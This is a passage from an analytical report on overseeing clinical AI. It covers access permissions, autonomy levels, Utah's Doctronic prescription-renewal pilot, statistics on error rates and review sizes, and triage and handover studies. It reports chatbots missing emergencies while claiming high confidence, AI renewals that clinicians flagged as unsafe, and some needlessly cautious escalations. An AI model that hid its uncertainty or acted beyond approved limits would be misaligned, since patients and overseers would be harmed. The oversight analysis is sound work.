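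Whether a hospital wants the assistant used for diagnosis or not, an access token cannot distinguish diagnosis from looking up a record. The same doctor may ask "What was her last oxygen reading?" and "Why is it falling?", and both questions draw on the same record. A hospital that excluded diagnosis would therefore have to rely on instructions, filters and its staff to prevent it. Saint-Luc at least took account of diagnostic uses in its regulatory filing, which notified Belgium's medicines agency of the assistant as a medical device that the hospital had built for its own use.

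### Connecting ChatGPT to Epic records

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced a connection between Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organisations. Hospitals can now buy something close to what Saint-Luc had to build. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare* reports that clinicians can ask which screenings a patient is due for or which laboratory results to look at before a visit.

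ChatGPT for Healthcare's connection to Epic can read records but not change them. According to Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare se integra con Epic para analizar historiales médicos* (2026), an administrator has to set it up, and each user signs in with their own Epic account. Users can see only the charts they could already open. Professionals with individual accounts can't use the connection, but eligible ones in the United States can install a separate add-on that searches public sources such as PubMed and a federal database of drug labels.

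The main difference from Saint-Luc is that OpenAI's connection brings information from the record into ChatGPT, so the hospital relies partly on a contract with the provider. US health privacy law requires such a contract before the hospital uses the product with identifiable patient information. OpenAI lists functions that the contract does not cover, and staff must keep patient information out of them. If an administrator can switch these functions off, the hospital can enforce this limit through permissions; otherwise it depends on staff following a policy.

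OpenAI reported that physicians rated answers drawn from patient records across 27 clinical uses and judged them safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings. Diario TI notes that the announcement lacked a full protocol and a breakdown of the errors, so a hospital cannot tell whether the remaining 40 or so ratings concern awkward wording or a missed drug allergy. Read-only access does not remove the risk from unsafe answers, because a doctor could believe one and act on it. UCSF Health in California, which piloted the connection to patient records, says its frontline teams are testing it in practice.

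Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer at UCHealth in Colorado, told Becker's that the health system uses AI agents for administrative documentation, scheduling, billing and patient flow, with strict permissions, full logs, live performance dashboards and an immediate kill switch. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted his remarks in April. The agents have no access to ordering. AI may recommend treatment and prepare an order in advance, but a clinician has to click "accept". Zane said that regulation, liability and culture set this limit, and that the models could already do more. If he is right, a hospital could remove this approval step without changing the technology, so it is important to know who may change the setting and on what evidence.

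### Agents that act for several people

The access token at Saint-Luc works well because one doctor asks about one patient. Permissions are harder to write for an agent that serves a whole department. If a manager and a trainee share an agent in the same conversation, the deployer has to decide whose access applies. Agents can also pass work to other agents. IMDA acknowledges that current authorisation systems, which mostly rely on fixed permissions for a single user, handle both situations poorly. It recommends that permissions expire after a set time or session and that agents be unable to transfer them.

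Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that provides data privacy infrastructure, describes strict permissions for a payroll agent in a case study for IMDA. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues a digital credential specifying which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the largest total it may transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected hardware environment, and the agent receives only reference codes. The hardware blocks any action outside the credential and logs the attempt. The agent cannot leak salary figures it never receives, which is a stronger guarantee than any promise about the model's behaviour. However, the credential would still allow a false expense claim just below the limit, so someone has to check the claims.

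In healthcare, permissions also depend on the patient's consent. A patient may agree to her record being used for her own care but not for analysis, and when one agent passes the data to another, that restriction may not be passed on with it. CHAI's guide proposes attaching the permitted purpose and the limits of consent to the data in every tool call and transfer, and requiring an analytics agent to refuse any work the patient hasn't agreed to. This would only work if every system in the chain read and enforced those limits.

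A deployer also has to know which agents it has. CHAI reports that one health system found roughly three agents built with approved low-code tools for every use case that had passed formal review. These tools let staff assemble software without programming. A builder may give an agent broad access and then forget about it, leaving the access in place. IMDA proposes a central register that issues every agent's identity and tracks its permissions. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, also restricts the agents in software it buys to the vendor's own system by default, which is easier to maintain than a register.

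CHAI's *Agentic AI*, which sets out how to test AI agents, also cautions that many workflows don't need one. It observes that a workflow that can be fully specified in advance is narrower and easier to monitor. Such a workflow is also easier to restrict. A program that always performs the same four steps needs permission only for those steps, while the deployer of an agent that plans its own steps has to guess what access it might reasonably need.

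### What software can enforce

Software can enforce a limit when it can check compliance from the request itself. It can check who is asking, which record the agent wants, which tool it has called, where a message is going, how much money is involved and whether the right person has approved. These checks don't require the software to understand the patient or the payroll. They do depend on correct settings, and one wrong role can open thousands of patient charts. IMDA therefore advises deployers to attempt forbidden actions before launch to confirm that the software blocks them.

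Permissions do not ensure that an assistant's advice is correct. At Saint-Luc, geriatricians used the assistant to gather the data for a score that estimates a patient's risk of bleeding. Griot and colleagues report that it found the raw data accurately but misinterpreted some of the score's components. It made these errors even though every permission had worked. The doctor was entitled to the record, the patient was the right one and the sources were genuine.

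A deployer can sometimes turn part of a quality requirement into a rule, such as a maximum dose, which catches gross errors but misses plausible ones. Similarly, a hospital that doesn't want its AI scribe to propose diagnoses can block it from filling in the assessment field, but the scribe can still write "consistent with pneumonia" in the paragraph above.

Premise 2 is therefore stronger for agents whose main risk lies in what they do, because deployers can block actions, than for assistants that only give answers. For example, a school can make it technically impossible for a homework helper to read other pupils' marks or send messages outside the school, but it has to rely mostly on an instruction to get the helper to explain fractions rather than just give the pupil the answers.

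## Deciding when the AI may act without a check

Premise 3 is that the deployer can start by giving the AI little autonomy and expand it as evidence supports doing so. Starting with little is easy. UCHealth, for example, requires a clinician's click on every order that AI prepares. Deciding when to remove that click is much harder. Utah has been working through such a decision in public since January 2026, when the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions with AI under an agreement that reduces doctors' checks in stages.

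### Levels of autonomy

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels for medical language models, numbered 0 to 3. At level 3, an agent plans its work and uses other software, but its actions wait in a queue until a person approves them. The scale has no level for a system that acts before a person checks what it plans to do. The table applies the four levels to prescriptions and adds two steps from the Utah agreement.

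| Level | Example | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 0: inform | Explains what a statin does | The reader, if anyone |
| 1: transform and gather information | Extracts the medication list from a discharge note | The doctor who uses the list |
| 2: support decisions | Recommends whether to renew a statin | The doctor, before deciding |
| 3: act under supervision | Prepares the renewal and queues it | The doctor, before it goes out |
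| Above the scale | Sends the renewal | A doctor reviews every renewal afterwards |
| Further above the scale | Sends the renewal | A doctor reviews a sample afterwards |

The deployer decides a system's autonomy level, which is separate from its capability, or what it can do. Doctronic's software has to carry out the same medical assessment whether a doctor reviews its renewals beforehand, afterwards or only now and then. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, chief executive Matt Pavelle said that during the stage when doctors review every renewal in advance, "the AI is still doing all the work". A hospital can keep a very capable model at level 1, extracting medication lists, for as long as it wants. A thermostat has almost no capability but acts without anyone's approval, because a mistake does little harm and people soon notice the cold.

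High scores on medical exam questions are weak evidence for raising an AI's level. Ye and colleagues want evaluators to show that a system is good enough for a defined purpose at a particular level. They would test levels 0 and 1 mainly for factual accuracy, and level 2 for whether the system's confidence matches how often it is right. Level 3 also needs tests of how safely the agent uses other software and whether people can audit what it did. Problems found at lower levels can also occur at higher ones. For example, an agent that prepares renewals can still misread a medication list.

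### The agreement between Utah and Doctronic

Doctronic runs a chatbot that answers health questions, and it sells video visits with doctors for $39. It is both the provider and the deployer of the renewal system, so the state of Utah sets some of the limits that a hospital would otherwise set. Utah does this through a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends named rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox.

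The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms on which Doctronic's software may authorise prescription renewals. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. During that time, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, or against a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber.

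A patient who wants a renewal first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and the drug, then checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the software asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI, can also ask for one. Patients pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

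The software may renew only the drugs on a list of 192 entries, which range from melatonin to drugs for heart failure. It may not start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the exclusions from the list as controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. It is unclear how officials applied the rule on laboratory monitoring, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. Nonalgorithmic points out that patients need blood tests to use either safely.

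The agreement reduces doctors' checks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals itself and physicians review every one afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic also has to analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the system's performance and clinical outcomes every year.

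Nonalgorithmic instead gives the numbers as 250 and then 1,000 requests for each group of medicines. The agreement's drug list has nine groups, so on that reading advance review could cover 2,250 requests. The difference affects how much the reviews can show about any one kind of drug.

Doctronic must report to the state every month how many requests the software accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It also submits redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases, along with user complaints and any harm it learns a renewal has caused. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the agreement. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection from enforcement.

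The agreement also names measures for judging each phase but sets no pass mark for any of them. For the first phase, the measures are the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions that physicians agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. The first and last concern how smoothly the service works. The agreement doesn't specify how often physicians must agree with the AI before advance review can stop.

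### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in a letter of April 20 it recommended immediate suspension. Its main clinical argument was that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, in which the doctor reassesses the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, the board wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

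State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they said the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before the next phase began. They also invited the board to examine the data with them, and objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

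The officials defended the first phase well by relying on advance review. But the pilot is meant to remove that review, so their answer doesn't address the later phases, which the board had more reason to fear.

Daniel Aaron, who teaches at the University of Utah and has degrees in law and medicine, told KUER (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*) that he saw flaws in how Doctronic collects data. He wanted the state to suspend and redesign the pilot because he thought it could harm patients and still yield poor data. Aaron also considers the system a medical device under federal law, which Utah cannot suspend. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought permission from the FDA.

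A more specific problem is that the software has limited information about the patient. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show her kidney function, blood pressure or a new diagnosis, or that a hospital doctor stopped the drug last month. In May, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or hold a free video visit, but recommended only that it offer both and record why patients decline. The office argued that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate, and that decisions in ordinary practice are often based on no better information. Utah pharmacists, for instance, can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

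That comparison has some force, since the alternative for some patients is running out of tablets, not an ideal consultation. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is the pilot's whole purpose. It also cited the physician's advance review as a reason not to require records, and that reason will no longer apply if the state moves the pilot to a stage without advance review. The state would then have to decide again whether to require records.

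The office also cited an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Any fair assessment has to count the harm from missed treatment. However, expired prescriptions are only one reason people stop taking medicines. Others include cost, side effects and forgetfulness, so the estimate doesn't show how many of those deaths faster renewals could prevent.

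Other critics worry that the pilot will lead to wider use of AI. In Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, calls it a slippery slope towards AI that orders diagnostic tests. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, considers most of the listed drugs low risk. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she worries that approving one use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended.

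### Results from the first nine months

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated the cases in which its software and physicians disagreed as carrying at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but officials judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

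TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives more detailed figures, released in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

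For every 1,000 such cases, the software recommended 720 renewals, about 65 of which physicians would have held back. It escalated the other 280, of which about 87 didn't need a physician. Physicians and the software agreed in about 85% of cases. The unnecessary escalations took time, but the office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system. The 65 renewals matter more for safety. If physicians reviewed a 5–10% sample of renewals afterward, all 65 would go to the pharmacy and physicians would later see three to seven of them.

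These results are limited because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare noted. Asking for a blood test doesn't prove that the renewal was dangerous, so the 9% should not be read as an error rate.

The figures through September are less favourable to the company. They come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and KUER published on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, compared with 72% in the May data. The two figures may count different things, because a patient who gives up halfway or asks for an unlisted drug has made a request but received no recommendation. Even so, the lower figure is the better starting point for estimating how much work the system saves.

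Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state is now checking its results with ten volunteer clinicians. Thirteen of the renewals they reviewed raised safety concerns, and in each of these both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Thirteen would be about 2% of 600 renewals, or 0.6% of all 2,317 requests. These findings don't show that a patient was injured, but the outside review found problems that were hard to infer from the claim of 97% agreement.

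### How much 250 clean reviews can prove

Suppose the first 250 reviews had found no serious error, meaning no renewal that could badly harm the patient. The software could still make such errors, but too rarely to have shown up yet. Simple arithmetic gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a clean record.

Let *p* be the true rate of serious errors and *n* the number of renewals that physicians review. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take as the 95% upper limit the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

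(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 250 clean reviews, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. Software that made a serious error in 1.2% of renewals would still get through 250 reviews without one about one time in twenty. After 1,000 clean reviews, the limit is 0.3%, or up to 300 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but physicians can't establish that from these reviews. They would need about 30,000 clean reviews to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

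One serious error in *n* reviews raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or from 1.2% to 1.9% for 250 reviews. Whoever decides whether a disagreement counts as serious therefore has a lot of influence over whether the pilot appears safe.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 2.4%. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same during the count, although Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and training on clinical outcomes. It also assumes that future patients resemble those already reviewed, but the office acknowledges that it doesn't know how the people who choose an AI renewal differ from other patients.

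An overall limit can hide a high error rate for a dangerous drug. If 250 reviews were spread evenly, each of the 192 listed drugs would get about 1.3. If 2% of requests were for apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, physicians would review five apixaban renewals. Finding no errors in those five would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. (This figure comes from the full equation because the 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.) Reviewing 250 requests in each drug group is much better, because the agreement lists apixaban in a group of only five drugs that prevent clots.

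Sampling in the third phase can't make up for too few reviews earlier. Patients made about 257 renewal requests a month through September. If the AI completed every one, a 5–10% sample would contain 13 to 26 renewals, and with a serious error rate of 0.3%, the chance of finding a serious error in a month would be less than 8%. A sample this small would reveal a sudden collapse in quality but would usually miss the rare, serious mistakes that most worry the board.

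### Agreement with physicians as a measure of safety

Agreement rates are easy to collect and available on the first day. A very low rate would be a good reason to stop, but a high one is harder to interpret. The May figures count a physician as agreeing if renewal seemed appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out the patient's failing kidneys, the physician may not have known about them either, and would then have agreed to a harmful renewal.

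Agreement also depends on how many requests are straightforward. If 95 of every 100 patients should get their renewal, software that approves everyone will agree with careful physicians 95% of the time and miss every dangerous case. An overall percentage also gives a disagreement over melatonin the same weight as one over a blood thinner. Doctronic partly addresses this by rating the risk of each disagreement, but that doesn't help with errors that the software and the physician both make.

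A fairer test would have physicians decide each case from the full health record without first seeing the AI's recommendation. The state could also give some of the same cases to doctors who handle ordinary renewals, since they make mistakes too. The office wants to judge the AI against ordinary practice, but it admits that national data on how thoroughly clinicians review individual renewals are limited. Without knowing how often doctors make mistakes on these cases, nobody can tell whether a 1% error rate would be better or worse than ordinary practice.

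To test how the software handles rare dangers, testers could submit 300 fictional requests that it should always escalate, such as one from a patient on apixaban who mentions black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. If the software escalated all 300, the upper limit on its rate of missing such cases would be 1%. If one real request in 100 is that dangerous, the overall rate of serious errors of this kind would be at most about one in 10,000. Establishing that limit from real requests alone would take 30,000 reviews with no such errors. But testers can only construct dangers they have thought of, and the estimate depends on knowing how common those dangers are among real patients.

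None of these tests measured what happened to patients afterwards. Under the agreement, Doctronic reports harm that it becomes aware of, but a patient who collapses at home may never tell the company. Establishing safety would require following patients through pharmacy and hospital records and comparing them with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

### The evidence for each step

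When physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, an error reaches the patient before anyone can catch it. The decision therefore depends on how soon the later review happens and whether it can still prevent harm. A doctor who spots a mistaken acne cream renewal a week later can phone the patient, who may have had some redness. A week on the wrong dose of a blood thinner may cause an irreversible haemorrhage. The same 250 clean reviews could therefore be ample evidence for ending advance review of the cream but far too little for the blood thinner.

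This is a reason to set the autonomy level for each task rather than for the whole system. In May the Utah office moved in that direction by proposing to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it proposed requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal, current laboratory results and a physician visit at about day 90. It also proposed changing the terms of service in which Doctronic disclaimed liability for malpractice. The state eventually dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

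Moving to sampling requires stronger evidence, because most errors will then go unseen. Officials or managers first have to decide what rate of serious error they can accept, which determines how many reviews they need. A rate of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 reviews with no serious errors for each group of similar cases. Many organisations won't have that many cases, but they can use constructed tests or keep the advance check, which is a good outcome when it doesn't take long. Low-stakes work needs much less evidence. A school that uses AI to text parents about absences might accept a 1.2% error rate, since a parent who gets the wrong message will usually ring the office the same morning.

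Utah announced three more clinical pilots on October 5 (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026), and their design answers some of the criticism. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists will review at first. August AI will renew maintenance medicines for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. Nolla Health will assess acne and write first-time prescriptions, which Doctronic is not allowed to do. Mello's prediction of a growing role for AI came true in less than a year, though the first-time prescribing is limited to eight acne treatments applied to the skin.

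August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, HealthDay reports. Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* describes a similar condition for Nolla. The Doctronic agreement bases the move from one phase to the next on the number of patients and doesn't mention written approval, although officials later told the board that safety had to come first. If written approval were required, reaching the 250th patient wouldn't be enough by itself, and a named official would have to justify the change.

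August AI's physicians will review 250 refills in advance and 1,000 afterwards. If regulators then allow sampling, physicians will still check at least 5% of prescriptions in every medication class, so that rarely used classes aren't missed. Nolla's review is smaller, covering 100 patients before prescriptions are sent, 400 afterwards in weekly reviews, and then at least 10% in monthly checks. Finding no errors in the first 100 would put an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, and finding none in all 500 would lower it to 0.6%. That may be good enough for creams whose side effects are mostly dryness or peeling.

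Outside involvement has grown too. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the state brought in outside evaluators. Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee its prescription reviews. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's programme. They could help provide the missing comparison by giving evaluators access to full patient records and to the renewals their own doctors handle.

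An official who gives written approval can justify almost any decision if they choose the pass mark after seeing the results, especially when a company is waiting to expand and patients like the service. It would be better to publish two error rates beforehand, one that permits the next phase and one that brings back advance review. The Utah office can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot at any time, but the agreement doesn't specify any result that would require it to.

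## Handing over the cases the AI should not handle

Premise 4 is that the system or the staff recognise cases outside the limits and hand them over to a person who can deal with them. This can fail because nobody notices that a case needs a person, or because the person who receives it can't deal with it in time.

### What triggers a handover

A deployer can have the system hand a case to a human when a fixed rule applies, when the system is too uncertain, or when the person it serves asks for a human.

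A fixed rule names something that software can check, such as a drug, a symptom or, in Doctronic's case, a newer prescription with a different dose. Staff can test the rule before launch, and it applies no matter how confident the model is. But it covers only what somebody thought to list. For example, a pupil who tells the homework helper that she can't face going home may not use any word on the school's list.

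An uncertainty trigger can catch cases that nobody listed. The software gives each answer a confidence score and hands over any case that scores below a threshold. The score may be the model's own rating or a measure such as how often the model gives the same answer when the question is repeated. Either way, the trigger misses wrong answers that score above the threshold.

Software can easily recognise a request such as "I want to speak to a nurse", but people have to know they need one before they will ask. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* that some people with psychiatric illness lack insight into it. Someone in a manic episode may want to discuss a grandiose plan with a chatbot and see no reason to ask for a doctor.

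### The share of cases kept and the error rate

Two quantities describe an uncertainty trigger: the share of cases the AI keeps and its error rate on those cases. A stricter threshold lowers the share and should also lower the error rate, because the least certain cases go to staff first.

Suppose a clinic's assistant receives 1,000 patient messages a day and hands some of them over to three nurses. Each nurse has seven hours a day for this work and needs six minutes per message, so together they can handle 210 messages a day. The error rates below are invented.

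| Threshold | Messages the AI keeps | Error rate among them | Wrong answers a day | Handovers a day | Nurse hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 900 | 4% | 36 | 100 | 10 |
| Medium | 800 | 2% | 16 | 200 | 20 |
| Strict | 600 | 1% | 6 | 400 | 40 |

The strict threshold gives the fewest wrong answers, but it sends the nurses 190 more messages a day than they can handle. After five days, 950 people are waiting, and a new message takes more than four days to reach a nurse. That delay may well do more harm than the ten additional wrong answers the clinic would give each day with the medium threshold.

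### How costs determine the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much worse a mistake is than a needless referral. Let *p* be the chance that the AI would get a case wrong, *M* the cost of that mistake, and *R* the cost of handing over a case that the AI would have got right. Keeping the case costs *p* × *M* on average, and handing it over costs (1 − *p*) × *R*. The software should therefore hand over the case when

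*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

If a mistake would do no more harm than a needless referral, as with a question about parking, the software should hand over only cases that the AI is more likely to get wrong than right. If a mistake would do 19 times as much harm, the software should hand over any case where the chance of a mistake is above 5%. For chest pain, a mistake might do 1,000 times as much harm, which puts the cut-off at about 0.1%. Few systems can estimate a chance that small, so the clinic is better off with a fixed rule that hands over every message about chest pain.

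In the clinic example, moving from the medium to the strict threshold hands over 200 more messages, of which the AI would have got ten (5%) wrong. The other 190 are needless referrals, so the move is worthwhile only if one mistake is worse than 19 needless referrals. Even this estimate is too favourable to the strict threshold, because *R* rises once the nurses have no time left and each needless referral delays someone who needs them.

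Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that language models are not yet safe for triage without a clinician, partly because their training doesn't reflect that one catastrophic miss is worse than many false alarms. They also accept that referring everyone does not solve the problem, since crowded emergency departments harm patients too.

### Whether models know what they don't know

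The formula is useful only if the system's estimate of *p* is roughly right. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this in psychiatry, with 15 chatbots and 112 written cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They also rated their own confidence as high in all 23, so a handover rule based on that rating would have caught none of them.

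However, the chatbots were good at ranking cases by urgency. They differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted the lines separately for each chatbot, accuracy improved without an increase in missed emergencies. They tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases, so it might not work as well on new ones. Still, it suggests that deployers should use cases with known answers to set a cut-off based on the urgency level the model assigns, and ignore the model's stated confidence.

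Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models a choice that many deployed systems lack: diagnose, ask for one more piece of information, or defer to a clinician. They tested the models on 50 synthetic patient records, revealing a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of each, which made 200 test situations. On identical evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra deferred at the first step in 25.5% of them, Qwen 3.8 in 16.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 1.5%. A hospital that switched models could therefore see its handovers rise or fall by a large factor without changing any of its rules.

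Yang and Wu also tested Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It diagnosed 137 of the 200 situations and got 32 wrong, or 23%. With all three options, it diagnosed 108 and got 30 wrong, or 28%. The difference in error rates could be chance, but the rate should have fallen clearly if Qwen had been giving up its hardest cases. With the third option, Qwen lost 43 diagnoses it had got right with two, and avoided 14 it had got wrong.

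Asking for more information should be less burdensome than handing over a case, but Qwen did not choose its questions well. It reached a correct diagnosis after 44% of its own questions and after 38% of questions picked at random, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the complete record, it asked for more information in half the cases. The test is limited because the patients were synthetic and nobody had established which cases a model should defer.

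Confidence scores have done better in at least one real service. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a telemedicine company whose AI made diagnoses in primary care. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases above a preset confidence threshold and 87.0% of cases below it. The score therefore helped identify less reliable diagnoses, but in most of the cases it filtered out, the AI had agreed with the clinician. The evaluation included only patients with a single, fairly clear problem, which leaves out many of those who most need a handover.

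### Tests of triage advice

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, so a chatbot that gives triage advice is deciding whether to hand the user over to a doctor. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. They reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

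That figure comes from two conditions. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. It therefore recognised textbook emergencies but often underestimated one that was still developing. It also sent people to a doctor in 65% of responses about problems they could safely have watched at home.

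The format of the test affected the result. The prompt told the system to choose one of four letters without asking questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same emergency cases, using one version of each. The models underestimated the urgency of 17% of the cases with the original prompt, 21% when the cases were rewritten in a patient's words but still required a letter, and 50% when the models could answer the rewritten cases freely. Two of the six models also judged the free-text answers, and they scored every miss as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The ketoacidosis answers counted as misses also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high. A clinician who checked a small sample rated most of the answers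 safe.

These results make the 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in ordinary use, though Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product. The results also matter for designing a handover, because a patient can act on "go in if your glucose is high", but the software has to either alert a nurse or not. It is safer to have the model output an urgency level separately from its written advice, and to test that output, than to have software infer the level from the advice.

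ChatGPT Health can also display a crisis message to users who mention suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven such scenarios. In the three most dangerous, the patient had a method in mind, and the message appeared in 16 of 96 responses. In the other four, it appeared in 25 of 128. In one scenario, it appeared every time when the patient described only symptoms and never when the same patient added laboratory results and vital signs. A fixed rule is supposed to prevent this inconsistency, so deployers should test the whole product, including any safety message built in by the provider.

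*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. GPT-4o was as accurate as the physicians on the original cases, at about 91%, but its accuracy fell by ten percentage points when the researchers made the patient's language more emotional or colloquial. To check that the rewording had not changed the medical facts, they looked separately at cases in which most physicians kept their recommendation. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point on average, while two of the models lost 13 points or more. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may be less sensitive to wording. A clinic can test its own assistant by rewriting test messages as a frightened,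 vague or joking patient would, then counting how many cases the assistant no longer hands over.

### What people leave out

All these triage tests gave the model the important facts, but real patients may leave some out, as a trial led from Oxford with 1,298 members of the public showed. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models in the trial identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given the full description. When participants described the same scenarios in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%, and people with a model did no better than a control group without one. Some participants left out details, and the models did not ask for them. In other conversations, the model mentioned the right condition, but the participant did not include it in their final decision.

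The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Sivanathan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When researchers gave the models a fifth of the history, the share of cases in which the models recognised that they couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. A clinician with so little information would nearly always ask more questions or refer the patient.

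Telling a model to ask questions can reduce its accuracy. A fixed interview seems to work better. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 13,917 people in which systems that systematically worked through a patient's symptoms produced more accurate diagnoses than systems that let the user lead. A clinic's assistant would therefore ask every patient with a headache how suddenly it started, even if the model would otherwise skip the question.

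Premise 4 is therefore fairly safe where the deployer can list the dangers and the software asks about each one, but weak where the deployer relies on the model to detect that something is missing.

### Alerts about pupils' distress

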